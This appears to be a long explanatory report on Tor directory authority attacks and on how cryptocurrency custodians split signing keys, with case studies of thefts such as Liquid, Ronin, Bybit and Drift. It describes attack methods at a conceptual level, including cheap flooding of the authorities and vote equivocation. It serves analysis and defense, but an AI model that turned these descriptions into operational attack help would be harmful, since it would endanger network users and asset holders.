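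No seizure followed, and *Tor Weekly News* reported on December 31 that the network had functioned normally throughout (harmony, 2014). The operator of a large group of exit relays had suspected physical interference with his servers, but later updates made that seem less likely. Somebody had also created many small exit relays at once, which the Tor Project stopped almost immediately. Neither event appeared to be related to the warning.

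The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether the authorities' locations would have protected them. The publicity may have deterred an attacker, since Dingledine thought that anyone who attacked would lose a huge amount of political goodwill, but the source may also have been mistaken.

### Flooding the authorities

An attacker needs no keys to stop the vote. In January 2021, attackers using many addresses repeatedly requested the signed list. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, report that traffic at one authority rose above 400 megabits per second, on a link with a capacity of about 250, and that the authority could not generate a new list for several hours. A reply to Myers (2023), in *Tor's history of D/DoS attacks; strategy for mitigation*, mentions periodic attacks against the authorities going back several years.

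Luo, Zhang and colleagues worked out the minimum flooding needed to stop the authorities from computing a list. If five of the nine authorities cannot communicate during the five minutes set aside for exchanging votes, the other four have only their own votes, one fewer than they need.

The researchers ran a private copy of Tor in a simulator and imitated the flood by limiting the bandwidth of five authorities. According to its log, an authority outside the attack received only four of the five votes it needed and produced no list. The researchers also varied the number of relays from 1,000 to 10,000 and found that bigger networks need more bandwidth for the vote, because each vote describes every relay. With 8,000 relays, an authority needed about 10 megabits per second. Earlier research estimated that a server under this kind of attack would have half a megabit per second left.

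At the going rate for hired attacks, disrupting one vote would cost about 7 cents, and disrupting every vote for a month $53.28. The estimate assumes that all five authorities have the capacity that one operator reported for their own authority in 2021. Speed measurements of the authorities gave similar figures. If their links were ten times faster, a month would still cost only about $550.

To make the whole network unavailable, an attacker would have to stop about 27 votes in a row, which would cost only around $2. Luo, Zhang and colleagues say that three hours without a new list would be enough, but clients can keep using an expired list for another day.

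Spreading the authorities across countries does not help against this attack, because their addresses are public and an attacker can flood a server in Vienna as easily as one in Boston. Having separate administrators doesn't help much either, unless some have much better connections or defenses than others.

The researchers propose a new protocol that would not fail after a short interruption. The authorities would accept late votes, which the current system refuses, and wait until they had votes from at least seven of the nine. They would then try repeatedly to agree on which set of votes to use, with a different authority coordinating each attempt. They could finish the round once a flood ended. The researchers' prototype took only seconds longer than the current system when the network was healthy, and it worked at low bandwidths where the current system failed.

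However, the new protocol tolerates at most two faulty authorities, whereas the present one is meant to tolerate four. An attacker would need to flood only three authorities, but would have to do so continuously. At the paper's prices, this would cost roughly $380 a month, about seven times the current cost but still very cheap. Governments could also block the list more easily. The three American authorities could do so without Germany's, because the other six would fall short of the seven needed.

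Tor does not appear to have adopted this design. Luo, Zhang and colleagues informed the Tor Project on December 30, 2024, and suggested additional defenses against flooding, but had received no direct response by the time they published. The Tor Project has said it will address the remaining weaknesses of this kind in Arti, a new version of Tor written in the programming language Rust. Arti had no directory authority software when the paper came out, and that software was still under development as of June 30, 2026, according to *Arti 2.5.0 released* (cve, 2026).

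An earlier proposal, the Tor Project's *258 dirauth dos*, would have authorities track how fast connections arrive from each address. This could help an authority handle a few sources that make too many requests, but it would help less against thousands of sources that fill its network link before it can sort the traffic.

### One authority, two votes

A single authority can also disrupt the vote from inside. In August 2010, an authority that behaved unexpectedly prevented the authorities from producing a list, according to *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* (Luo, Bhat and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes a worse problem, in which one dishonest authority sends different votes to different authorities and can sometimes get valid signatures on two different lists in the same hour.

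Suppose the eight honest authorities split four to four on whether to list a relay. The ninth, which is dishonest, tells the four in favor that it votes yes, so they count five votes for the relay and sign a list that includes it. It tells the other four that it votes no, so they count only four votes for the relay and sign a list without it. The dishonest authority then signs both lists, so each has five signatures.

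The dishonest authority can publish one list and keep the other for a particular victim. A client that gets the hidden list will accept it because it has five genuine signatures. An attacker who wants to add their own relays can create the even split by registering those relays with only four of the honest authorities. The attacker also has to deliver the hidden list to the victim. A new client picks its source at random, so it might ask the dishonest authority. The connection is also unencrypted, so an attacker on the victim's network could substitute the list in transit.

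The researchers tested a version of this in a simulated network with three dishonest authorities out of nine. They misled two honest authorities into signing a list that exaggerated a relay's speed, giving it five signatures. They also point out that one dishonest authority could stop the vote by getting each honest authority to compute a different list.

The table therefore overstates how many more authorities an attacker needs if they control a server while the authorities are voting. Whoever broke into moria1 in November 2022 was four authorities short of a majority, but under the right conditions one authority would have been enough. Luo, Bhat and colleagues had told the Tor Project about the weakness in April 2022.

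Public monitoring did not cover this attack at the time. The Tor Project's monitor collected one copy of each vote from the authority that cast it, so a dishonest authority could give the monitor the version that matched the published list. The researchers wrote an addition to the monitor, TorEq, which collects from every authority the votes it received from all the others and compares them. This takes just under four minutes and uses about eight times as much data as before. The Tor Project added TorEq to its code on August 11, 2023, more than 15 months after the first report.

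TorEq can reveal a conflict but can't prevent one. Someone still has to act on the warning, and an attacker who controls both the monitor and an authority can hide the conflict. TorEq also can't examine the years before it existed. The archives contain only the published lists and votes, so the researchers cannot rule out past use of the method. The only trace would be missing signatures, which can also have innocent causes.

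The researchers designed a preventive protocol called DirCast, in which the authorities tell one another what they received before signing anything. In their tests, it needed changes to only about 8 percent of the code and none to clients. The Tor Project had not adopted it by 2025, when Luo, Zhang and colleagues wrote that there had been little effort to discuss a real fix. DirCast relies on messages arriving on time, so it would still be vulnerable to flooding.

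### Missing votes and changes of operator

The set of directory authorities changes slowly. A log that a user posted under the Tor Project's statement on the 2010 break-in lists seven authorities, five of which still vote. One of the other two, urras, was removed in 2016, which took careful coordination. According to Luo, Bhat and colleagues, the newest authority joined in 2017.

Operators have also removed an authority as a precaution. In December 2022 the Tor Project announced that it was temporarily dropping faravahar, because some of those involved were uncomfortable with its location in the network of Team Cymru, an American security company. The Tor Project still supported its operator, Sina Rabbani, who was to bring it back once he had found another host. Faravahar's current entry on nothingtohide.nl begins in late August 2023, which suggests that this took about nine months. The eight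 remaining authorities still needed five signatures, so during that time the network could tolerate the loss of three authorities instead of four. The move meant that Team Cymru could no longer interfere with the server, but the new host is also in the United States, so the same government still could.

Two other authorities, gabelmoo and longclaw, have entries on the same site that begin around July 19, 2026, although neither authority is new. Both appeared in an automatic notice from the Tor Project (2026) in March about whether to give a relay the BadExit flag. Records of the hourly votes show a gap that fits these dates. *The HSDir Population Was Still About 37% Below Its June Plateau* (2026), an analysis by the relay operator 1aeo, reports that only seven votes counted from July 9 until the afternoon of July 20, and only six in two of those hours. By 8 p.m. UTC on July 20, nine votes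 counted again.

1aeo does not name the missing authorities, but gabelmoo and longclaw are the obvious candidates. The new dates most likely mean that they came back with new relay identity keys. Moria1's entry begins in December 2022, the month its keys changed, so the site probably treats an authority with a new key as a new server. The Tor Project does not seem to have announced a reason, and the keys could have changed because of a planned move, a hardware failure or a break-in.

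In August the Tor Project highlighted advice to update to version 0.4.9 by September and linked to a forum thread about a list without enough recognized signatures. New signing identities at two authorities could contribute to such an error, but an older client would still recognize the other seven, so the error probably had another cause as well.

In July, the authorities kept publishing lists for about eleven days with two votes missing, and even in the two worst hours they had one more vote than the threshold required. On November 16, the Tor Project's public monitor, *Consensus Health* (2026), included both gabelmoo and longclaw. Anyone watching in July could have counted the missing votes, but they could not have known from the count whether an operator was moving a server or dealing with an intruder.

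## How institutional cryptocurrency wallets split signing keys between regions

Tor's authorities replace their signed list every hour, so a bad list soon goes out of use. But a signature that moves cryptocurrency usually has a permanent effect, because no bank can reverse the payment. Anyone with the private key to a bitcoin address, including a thief, can spend the coins there, because the computers that maintain the blockchain, the public record of payments, check only whether the signature is valid.

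The keys may also be needed at any hour. IANA uses the DNS root key about four times a year, but a busy exchange pays customers around the clock and can't gather three people in a safe room for each withdrawal. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for exchanges, funds and other institutions therefore keep most of it in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, and a smaller amount in hot wallets, whose keys are on connected machines. The industry calls these companies custodians, but "custody company" is clearer because one company may control every share of a key.

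### Multisignature

Multisignature resembles Tor's vote. Each holder has a complete key, and a payment needs valid signatures from several of them. A 2-of-3 bitcoin wallet works like this:

1. Three holders each generate a private key on their own device and tell the others only the matching public key.
2. Wallet software writes a rule that lists the three public keys and requires two signatures. It computes the wallet's address from this rule, and customers send coins there.
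3. When a payment is due, someone drafts the transaction and sends it to the holders.
4. Two holders check the amount and destination, sign on their own devices and return their signatures.
5. Someone attaches both signatures and sends the transaction to the network, where every computer that verifies payments checks them against the rule.

The keys never have to be in one place, so the holders can live on different continents. The rule is fixed for coins already at the address, and nobody can lower the threshold later by changing the wallet software. (Malicious software could still trick two holders into approving the wrong payment.)

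Because the rule is fixed, replacing a holder also requires the others to create a new address and move all the coins there. Each signature takes up space on the blockchain, which raises the fee. In the traditional form, once the wallet makes a payment, anyone can see the threshold and which keys signed. Some blockchains don't have multisignature built in. On Ethereum, for example, a program stored on the blockchain usually counts the signatures, and a bug in that program can lose the money.

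### Threshold signatures

In a threshold signature scheme, several holders of key shares jointly compute a signature that looks as if a single key produced it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method for Schnorr signatures, which bitcoin has accepted since 2021.

An ordinary Schnorr private key is a number d. The public key is d·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but with numbers of realistic size nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the result. The signer does the following:

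- Pick a secret random number k, called a nonce, and compute R = k·G.
- Hash R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge.
- Compute s = k + c·d.

The signature consists of R and s. Anyone can check it by testing whether s·G equals R plus c times the public key. The nonce keeps the private key d hidden.

The holders first need shares of a key that nobody knows. RFC 9591 specifies signing but not joint key generation. In the usual method, each holder acts as the dealer for one part of the key. The example below uses a 2-of-3 scheme and arithmetic modulo 11, as in the earlier example of Shamir's method. Each holder picks a random line and sends each of the others their point on it.

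| | First holder receives | Second holder receives | Third holder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first holder's line, 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| From the second holder's line, 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From the third holder's line, 2 + 7x | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| **Share (the sum)** | **10** | **2** | **5** |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the private key is 7. This is the same line as before, with the same shares, but no dealer chose it. The first holder contributed 1 to the key, the second 4 and the third 2, and none of them knows the other two numbers. They publish 1·G, 4·G and 2·G, which add up to the public key, 7·G. They also publish their slopes multiplied by G, so that each recipient can check the points they received.

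Suppose the first two holders want to sign a payment. In the first round, they pick nonces of 4 and 9 and publish 4·G and 9·G. The nonces add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so R is 2·G. Both holders can now compute the challenge; say it is 3.

In the second round, each holder computes a partial signature. To find the value of a line at zero from its points at 1 and 2, one doubles the first and subtracts the second, so the shares get weights of 2 and −1:

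- First holder: 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which leaves 9
- Second holder: 9 + 3 × (−1) × 2 = 3
- Sum: 9 + 3 = 12, which leaves 1

Someone with the whole key, 7, and a nonce of 2 would have computed 2 + 3 × 7 = 23, which also leaves a remainder of 1. The two holders have therefore produced the correct signature without anyone calculating the whole key. Whoever adds the partial signatures sees only 9 and 3, and the nonces hide the key shares used to compute them.

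FROST gives each signer two nonces and combines them using a hash that depends on the message and on what all the signers published. Without this step, an attacker who took part in many signing sessions at once could combine the results to forge a signature on a message the others had never seen. Signers must never use the same nonces twice, because comparing the two partial signatures could reveal the signer's key share. A device that stores unused nonces could reuse them if it is restored from an old backup.

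The final signature is indistinguishable from an ordinary one, as romarq explains in *FROST Threshold Signatures*. This keeps fees low and hides the wallet's security arrangements. But an auditor can't tell from the blockchain which holders signed, or even whether more than one did, so the custody company has to keep its own reliable records.

FROST is fairly new in practice. Bitcoin Optech (2025), a technical newsletter, reported in July that signing devices using it were available. The same issue reported that the exchange Gemini and its custody service now let customers send coins to taproot addresses, which accept Schnorr signatures. Bitcoin had adopted taproot addresses more than three and a half years earlier.

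### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Ethereum and older types of bitcoin address use ECDSA signatures instead. The formula is s = (z + r·d) / k, where z is a hash of the message and r comes from R. Schnorr adds the nonce to a multiple of the key, so each holder can compute part of the sum alone. ECDSA divides by the nonce, so the holders have to multiply one shared secret by another.

Suppose two signers hold numbers u₁ and u₂ that add up to 1/k, and numbers d₁ and d₂ that add up to the private key. The product they need is

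(u₁ + u₂)(d₁ + d₂) = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + u₁d₂ + u₂d₁

The first signer can compute u₁d₁ and the second can compute u₂d₂, but each of the last two terms needs one secret number from each signer. The signers can compute these terms without revealing the numbers by using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers, or a similar technique. Each signer may also have to prove that their encrypted inputs are well formed, since a carefully chosen bad input could expose the other signer's share.

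Threshold ECDSA works, but it needs more messages and much more code than FROST. A programmer who leaves out one of the proofs may not notice anything wrong until somebody exploits the omission.

### Replacing the shares without changing the key

Holders can also replace their shares without a dealer, through a share refresh. They again pick random lines and exchange points, but every line must equal zero at x = 0. Each holder adds the new points to their existing share.

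If the new lines in the example add up to 4x, the shared line changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 7x. The shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, but the value at zero is still 7. A thief who stole the first holder's share before the refresh and the second holder's afterward would have 10 and 10. The line through those points is flat, so the thief would calculate the secret as 10 instead of 7.

Refreshing the key shares does not change the wallet's address, so no coins have to move. A company could refresh the shares every night, and a thief would then need two from the same day. The holders must also erase old shares from their backups. A refresh does not protect against a flaw that exposes all the current shares at once.

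Holders can use a related procedure to issue shares to new people or change the threshold. But two former holders who secretly kept their old shares could still rebuild the key and spend the coins. Multisignature is safer in this respect because moving the coins to a new address makes the old keys useless.

### One key with divided backups

The third design resembles the arrangement for the DNS root. The company generates a complete key in an HSM or on an offline computer. It then either splits a backup of the key with Shamir's method or encrypts the backup and splits the encryption key. It stores the shares in vaults in several cities or countries. For each payment from a cold wallet, staff carry the unsigned transaction to the device and bring the signature back. If the device fails, they collect enough shares to restore the key on another one.

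Here the threshold applies to recovering the key. Several employees may have to approve each payment, but their approval only unlocks a machine that holds the whole key, so backup vaults in five countries don't protect against someone who controls that machine.

| Design | Where a complete key exists | What enforces the threshold for payments | How to replace a holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisignature | Each holder has one of several complete keys | The blockchain's rules | Move the coins to a new address |
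| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders generated it jointly | The mathematics | Issue new shares |
| One key with divided backups | In the signing device | The device and its operator | Change who can unlock the device, and reissue the backup shares |

### One company, several vaults

Any of these designs can spread keys or shares across several countries while one company controls them all.

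Coinbase says it keeps pieces of its offline keys in vaults in different places, but it treats the locations as confidential. A prospectus from BlackRock's iShares names Coinbase Custody Trust Company as the bitcoin custodian of one of its trusts. The Osprey Bitcoin Trust attached an agreement with the same company to its report for 2024, so an investor who bought both funds to spread the risk would still depend on one company's keys.

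These documents are good evidence of which company is responsible, because a fund can face legal action over false statements to investors. They are weaker evidence about vaults and thresholds, because a fund largely has to rely on what the custody company says. Auditors can check more, using a common standard called SOC 2 to test whether a company's controls worked as it described them. But companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Like the audits of the DNS root key, a SOC 2 audit can't show how the company would respond to a court order.

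BitGo, another American custody company, is known for 2-of-3 wallets. By its own account, customers who want to keep control hold two keys and BitGo holds the third, so they can spend the coins without BitGo, but BitGo can't spend them alone. In its full custody service, BitGo holds all three keys and can meet the same threshold by itself.

Fireblocks, which sells wallet technology to other companies, says its support for hardware security modules and offline key generation helps customers meet Hong Kong's standards. Those features affect how safely a customer can make and store a key, but not who controls it. Fireblocks is better known for threshold signatures in which it holds some key shares, the customer holds another, and a payment requires both parties. With a customer in Singapore and a provider in New York, organizations in two countries could each block a payment.

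Suppose a company gives each of its offices in five countries one share of a signing key and requires three shares to sign. If police can only search the office in their own country, police in three countries would have to act to obtain enough shares. But a court in the country where the company has its headquarters may be able to force a signature alone, because managers there can tell employees elsewhere to sign. Holding the shares in separate subsidiaries would make such a court order harder to enforce, but the parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors.

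### Rules on where keys must be

Regulators may want keys kept in one jurisdiction rather than split between countries. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) requires the trading platforms it licenses to keep customers' private keys in Hong Kong, along with the seeds (the master numbers from which a wallet generates its keys). According to Charltons' *FSTB and SFC Conclude Consultation on Licensing Regime for Virtual Asset Custodians*, a platform must hold customers' assets through an associated company, and Part X of the SFC's guidelines covers key management.

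The rule is probably meant to let local authorities recover customers' money if a platform collapses or its owners disappear. But it also lets one government reach the signing threshold, however many vaults the platform uses. Threshold signatures make the rule harder to interpret, because a share is not a key. If a platform kept two of five shares in Hong Kong and needed three to sign, it might argue that part of the key was there, but the authorities couldn't use those shares without a third from abroad.

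In August 2025, the SFC issued a circular with more detailed expectations. According to Charltons Quantum, it requires platforms to generate seeds and keys offline, store them in certified HSMs and back them up securely. These requirements fit most naturally with keeping a complete key in one device. The circular applies only to licensed platforms, but the law firm Mallesons (2025) observes that Hong Kong's other regulated sectors, including banks, tend to adopt similar expectations.

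Hong Kong also plans to license custody companies that don't run a trading platform. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Concludes Consultations on Regulation of Virtual Asset Dealing* (2026) dates the government's conclusions on the proposal to December 24, 2025, and Charltons reports that the authorities intended to introduce a bill in 2026. If the new licenses had the same location rule, international companies might need separate keys for customers in Hong Kong.

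The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, by contrast, generally requires a custody company to have its registered office and effective management in the EU, along with at least one director who lives there, but it has no equivalent rule that keys must stay in the EU. A regulator with authority over a company's managers may not need the keys to be stored nearby.

### Liquid and its fifteen signers

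The Liquid Network divides its keys among separate companies. The bitcoin technology company Blockstream developed Liquid as a sidechain, a separate blockchain linked to bitcoin. Users send bitcoin to a wallet controlled by the Liquid Federation and receive the same amount of a token called LBTC, which they can trade faster and more privately than bitcoin. To get bitcoin back, they destroy the LBTC and the federation pays them from its wallet.

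Fifteen members of the Liquid Federation each run a machine called a functionary, with one key in a hardware security module. According to Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?*, eleven must sign to spend bitcoin from the federation's wallet, so five can block a payment. At least eleven must also accept each new block of Liquid transactions. The whole federation has more than 80 members (Sawinyh, *Liquid Network*, 2026), but only these fifteen approve payments and blocks.

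Blockstream describes the fifteen functionaries as established cryptocurrency companies around the world, which is too vague to show how many countries it takes to reach the threshold. If five countries had three functionaries each, it would take four countries to spend the bitcoin but only two to block a payment. A country with five functionaries could block every payment by itself.

Blockstream's *What is a Liquid Network functionary?* explains that the HSMs also restrict payments, signing only those that go back to the federation or to an address on an approved list. Changing the list takes three days, so a thief who took over eleven functionaries couldn't immediately send the money to a new address.

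### Liquid's recovery keys

Liquid's bitcoin is held in an 11-of-15 wallet, so losing five keys can make it unspendable. To prevent this, Liquid has three recovery keys, any two of which can spend the bitcoin after a delay. When Adam Back, Blockstream's co-founder, described these keys in 2020, Blockstream held all three, offline and in different parts of the world. Requiring signatures from eleven separate companies therefore protected the bitcoin only if Blockstream was unable to use two of its own recovery keys.

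A timelock, a rule enforced by the bitcoin network, was supposed to prevent that. The recovery keys would not work on a new deposit for 4,032 blocks, or about 28 days. When the federation made a payment, the change returned to its wallet had a lock of about 14 days. The functionaries were supposed to restart each lock before it expired by sending the coins back to the same wallet. The locks would expire and let Blockstream recover the money only if Liquid stopped working for a long time.

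On June 25, 2020, the lock on 870 bitcoin expired while Liquid was working normally. The coins had been waiting since June 11, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*, which is consistent with a 14-day lock. James Prestwich, the developer who publicized the problem, said that for about an hour, two of the three recovery keys were enough to spend the coins. Back (2020), in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue*, put the period at 40 minutes and said that nobody had ever accessed the recovery keys. The functionaries then moved the coins with the usual eleven signatures.

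The cause was a mismatch between settings in the HSMs and in the servers that gave them instructions, so the functionaries sometimes restarted a clock shortly after it had run out. Blockstream already knew about this but had put off the repair, partly because Liquid held little money at the time. Deposits then grew from 100 bitcoin in December 2019 to more than 2,000 by the following June. Pandemic lockdowns also delayed the repair by making it almost impossible to update the HSMs, which required someone to handle each device in person to protect the keys from remote attackers.

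Blockstream worked around the problem by changing the servers' software instead. Only one or two functionaries needed the change for it to work, and by July 3 four had it. The updated servers would try to restart each clock seven days early. The disadvantage was that the recovery keys would start to work seven days after a real shutdown instead of the intended fourteen.

Blockstream was also preparing an upgrade that would let the federation lengthen the delay and reassign or disable the recovery keys, according to Liquid Network's *Dynamic Federations Progress Report*. On October 4, 2021, during a planned change to prepare for the upgrade, an error in the shared settings stopped the functionaries, run by fifteen separate companies, from signing blocks, though the money was safe. Liquid Network's *Liquid Hard Fork Diagnostic Report* recounts that developers delivered a fix within hours, but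 installing it took some coordination because the operators were spread around the world.

The recovery route still existed in 2026. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that recovery required two of three backup keys and a delay of 8,064 blocks, or about 56 days. This delay is twice the longest in Blockstream's description, so the federation had probably used its new power to lengthen it.

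### Eleven valid signatures on a mistake

On September 6, 2026, an attacker took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the federation's wallet without stealing a key. The federation's holdings fell from about 4,205 bitcoin to 197, according to Singh (2026) in *Who is Adam Back, the Bitcoin pioneer behind Blockstream and Liquid?*.

The flaw was in Elements, the software that runs Liquid. Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so the software has to check that the hidden inputs and outputs balance and that no amount is negative. *Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends 10 coins to create one output of −4,000 and another of 4,010. These add up to 10, but the person can abandon the negative output and keep the 4,010, a gain of 4,000 coins. Elements stored the results of earlier checks to save time, and the attacker exploited an error in how it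 did so.

The attacker then exchanged the invented LBTC for bitcoin through SideSwap, a service with an address on the approved list. The functionaries' HSMs correctly confirmed that the address was approved and that someone had destroyed the right amount of LBTC, but they could not detect that the LBTC should never have existed. The payment combined 83 earlier deposits and leftover amounts in the wallet, each of which needed eleven signatures, so the functionaries produced 913 signatures for the fraudulent withdrawal.

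Narula writes that even 100,000 functionaries would not have made a meaningful difference. This is right if they all run the same software, but different software might have helped. A computer at mempool.space, a separate monitoring service, rejected the block that led to the withdrawal. Narula reports that some machines were running slightly different versions of Elements. If five functionaries had rejected the block, it could have had at most ten of the eleven signatures it needed.

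A limit on large withdrawals would have helped too. Sawinyh found that the functionaries kept approving small withdrawals for more than two hours after 95 percent of the money was gone. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* (2026) quoted critics who objected that one party's software update could defeat the whole federation. Each operator had to install updates itself, but that protects against a bad update only if operators review the code first or wait for someone else to review it. Elements was open source, and Liquid Network's *Expanding Transparency* had announced the release of the functionaries' code too, so outsiders could have looked for the flaw, but the attacker apparently found it first.

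The attacker returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day and demanded a 10 percent reward for the rest, which Blockstream refused to pay. According to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026), Blockstream made up the missing 600 bitcoin, and on November 3 the federation announced that it could again back every LBTC. The federation also said it was preparing changes to its governance and technical safeguards and would give details later.

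## Thefts, lost keys and court orders in split-key cryptocurrency custody

The attacker who emptied Liquid's wallet in September 2026 got eleven valid signatures without stealing a key. Several other wallets and networks that divide control among keyholders have failed, some through theft and some through lost keys. In two other cases, people with enough keys used them to take assets back from thieves.

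| Case | Date | Approvals needed | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StakeHound | 2021 | 3 of 4 | $74 million | Two key shares became unusable |
| Ronin | March 2022 | 5 of 9 | $625 million | One company's systems gave access to five keys |
| Oasis | February 2023 | 4 of 12 | $140 million | Signers retrieved stolen assets under a court order |
| Multichain | May to July 2023 | Several | About $237 million | Police detained the man who controlled all the servers |
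| Prime Trust | Found in December 2021, public in June 2023 | Several | $39 million | The company lost its means of access |
| Bybit | February 2025 | Several | $1.5 billion | Signers saw a false transaction |
| Drift | April 2026 | Several | $285 million | Attackers obtained approvals in advance |
| Arbitrum | April 2026 | 9 of 12 | $71 million | A council moved stolen assets without the thieves' key |

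### Holders who were not independent

Ronin is a blockchain used for Axie Infinity, a game by the company Sky Mavis. A bridge connected it to Ethereum, holding customers' deposits on one blockchain and issuing matching tokens on the other, much as Liquid does. Five of nine machines called validators had to sign to release a deposit. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so in theory an attacker had to compromise at least two organizations.

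On March 23, 2022, an attacker took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, from Ronin. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the total value at $625 million. According to Sky Mavis's own account, Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker got in through an employee who fell for a targeted phishing message, then reached the company's four validators.

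The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organization. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, so Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis's systems to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it three months later. From November on, anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's network could reach the threshold without breaking into a second organization.

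Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a customer complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state. Sky Mavis promised to repay customers, partly from a $150 million funding round, and scheduled the bridge to reopen in late June.

Sky Mavis explained in the first public notice, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), that it had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck. It raised the threshold to eight after discovering the theft. A threshold of six would have stopped this attacker. With eight of nine validators required, two stuck ones would halt every withdrawal.

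Sky Mavis also called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have 21 within three months. More validators help only if different people control them. If Sky Mavis had run 11 of 21 and the threshold had been a simple majority, an attacker who broke into its network could still have obtained enough keys. If nine independent operators had run the original nine validators, the attacker would have needed five separate break-ins.

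Multichain, another bridge operator, split its keys among servers using multi-party computation, which includes threshold signatures. On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took its chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. In a statement republished by Binance (2023), the team said the people who operated the key servers had lost access. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in to it. Police also took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases (lists of words that can restore a wallet), according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*.

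About $130 million left Multichain on July 6 and 7. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the team called this transfer "abnormal" and said it did not know who was responsible. The team said Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more a few days later to keep it safe. Police then detained her as well. Blockworks' *Multichain*, however, also attributes the first transfer to Zhaojun and his sister, and The Block says the sister held $220 million. All three reports rely on a statement from a team that had lost access to its own servers, so they are weak evidence of who took the first $130 million.

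The cryptography may have worked as designed, but one man controlled the account that each server ran under. Whoever controls such an account can usually shut the server down or copy its disk. Operators spread across ten countries would have been locked out just as quickly. The security of a divided key therefore depends on who rents the machines as well as who operates them.

### Signers who could not check what they approved

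On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit began a routine transfer from a cold wallet on Ethereum. The wallet required signatures from several people, who signed through a web page supplied by another company, Safe. The page showed an ordinary internal transfer. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the signers were actually approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took about $1.5 billion.

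Bybit published an interim report by the security firm Sygnia five days later. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the Lazarus Group seems to have broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to add malicious code to the page. The page worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction. DL News reported that investigators had found no break-in at Bybit itself, and that a second firm, Verichains, had reached the same conclusions. Safe accepted the findings and rebuilt its systems.

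No key had left its holder. Enough authorized people signed, and the program on the blockchain counted their signatures correctly. Requiring more signatures would only have shown the same false page to more people, and signers in different countries would all have loaded it from the same supplier.

The hash that Verisign reads aloud at the DNS root ceremony guards against this kind of deception, because an attacker would have to tamper with both Verisign's copy of the file and the laptop. Bybit's signers could have made a similar check before signing by viewing the transaction on a separate device with software from a different supplier. The device would have shown a change to the wallet's program instead of a transfer. One signer who did this could have warned the others before they reached the threshold.

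This kind of check takes time, which matters little when it is done four times a year but a great deal for an exchange that makes payments all day. A matching hash also proves only that the signers have the file the sender meant to send, so they still need to judge whether the request makes sense. Automated monitoring may not catch a bad request either. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, a security researcher points out that when an attacker has gained privileged access by deception, transactions can look normal to a system trained to spot unusual patterns.

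Signers can also approve something too early. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, gave administrative powers to its Security Council. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes how attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors in person at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. They eventually got the council to sign what amounted to a blank check. The signatures stayed valid until someone used them, and Drift's rules imposed no waiting period on administrative changes.

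On April 1, 2026, the attackers used these powers to make Drift accept a worthless token as collateral, after inflating its price with fake trades. They also removed the withdrawal limits, then took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes.

An expiration date on signatures or a waiting period for Drift's administrative changes might have prevented the theft. Signatures on the DNS root's list of keys expire after 21 days, and any change to Liquid's list of approved addresses takes three days. A delay of even one day would have given Drift's council time to notice that somebody was using its signatures. It would also have slowed the council's response to a real emergency, which is a common reason for not having a delay.

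### Flaws in shared software

On August 9, 2023, Fireblocks announced that its researchers had found serious flaws, which they named BitForge, in threshold-signature software. According to Fireblocks' *BitForge*, more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects used affected code. An attacker who had compromised one participant in the signing could exploit the flaws to learn the complete key, even if signing normally required two or three participants.

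Some of the flawed software followed a published method that lacked a necessary proof that the other participants' inputs were valid. The method had been changed in 2020 to fix an earlier flaw, and the change introduced this one. Blockworks' *Crypto wallets patch zero-day vulnerabilities to safeguard user funds* compares the method to a faulty blueprint, which produces a faulty building even if the builders follow it carefully. In other software, programmers had departed from a different published method in how they handled failed signatures.

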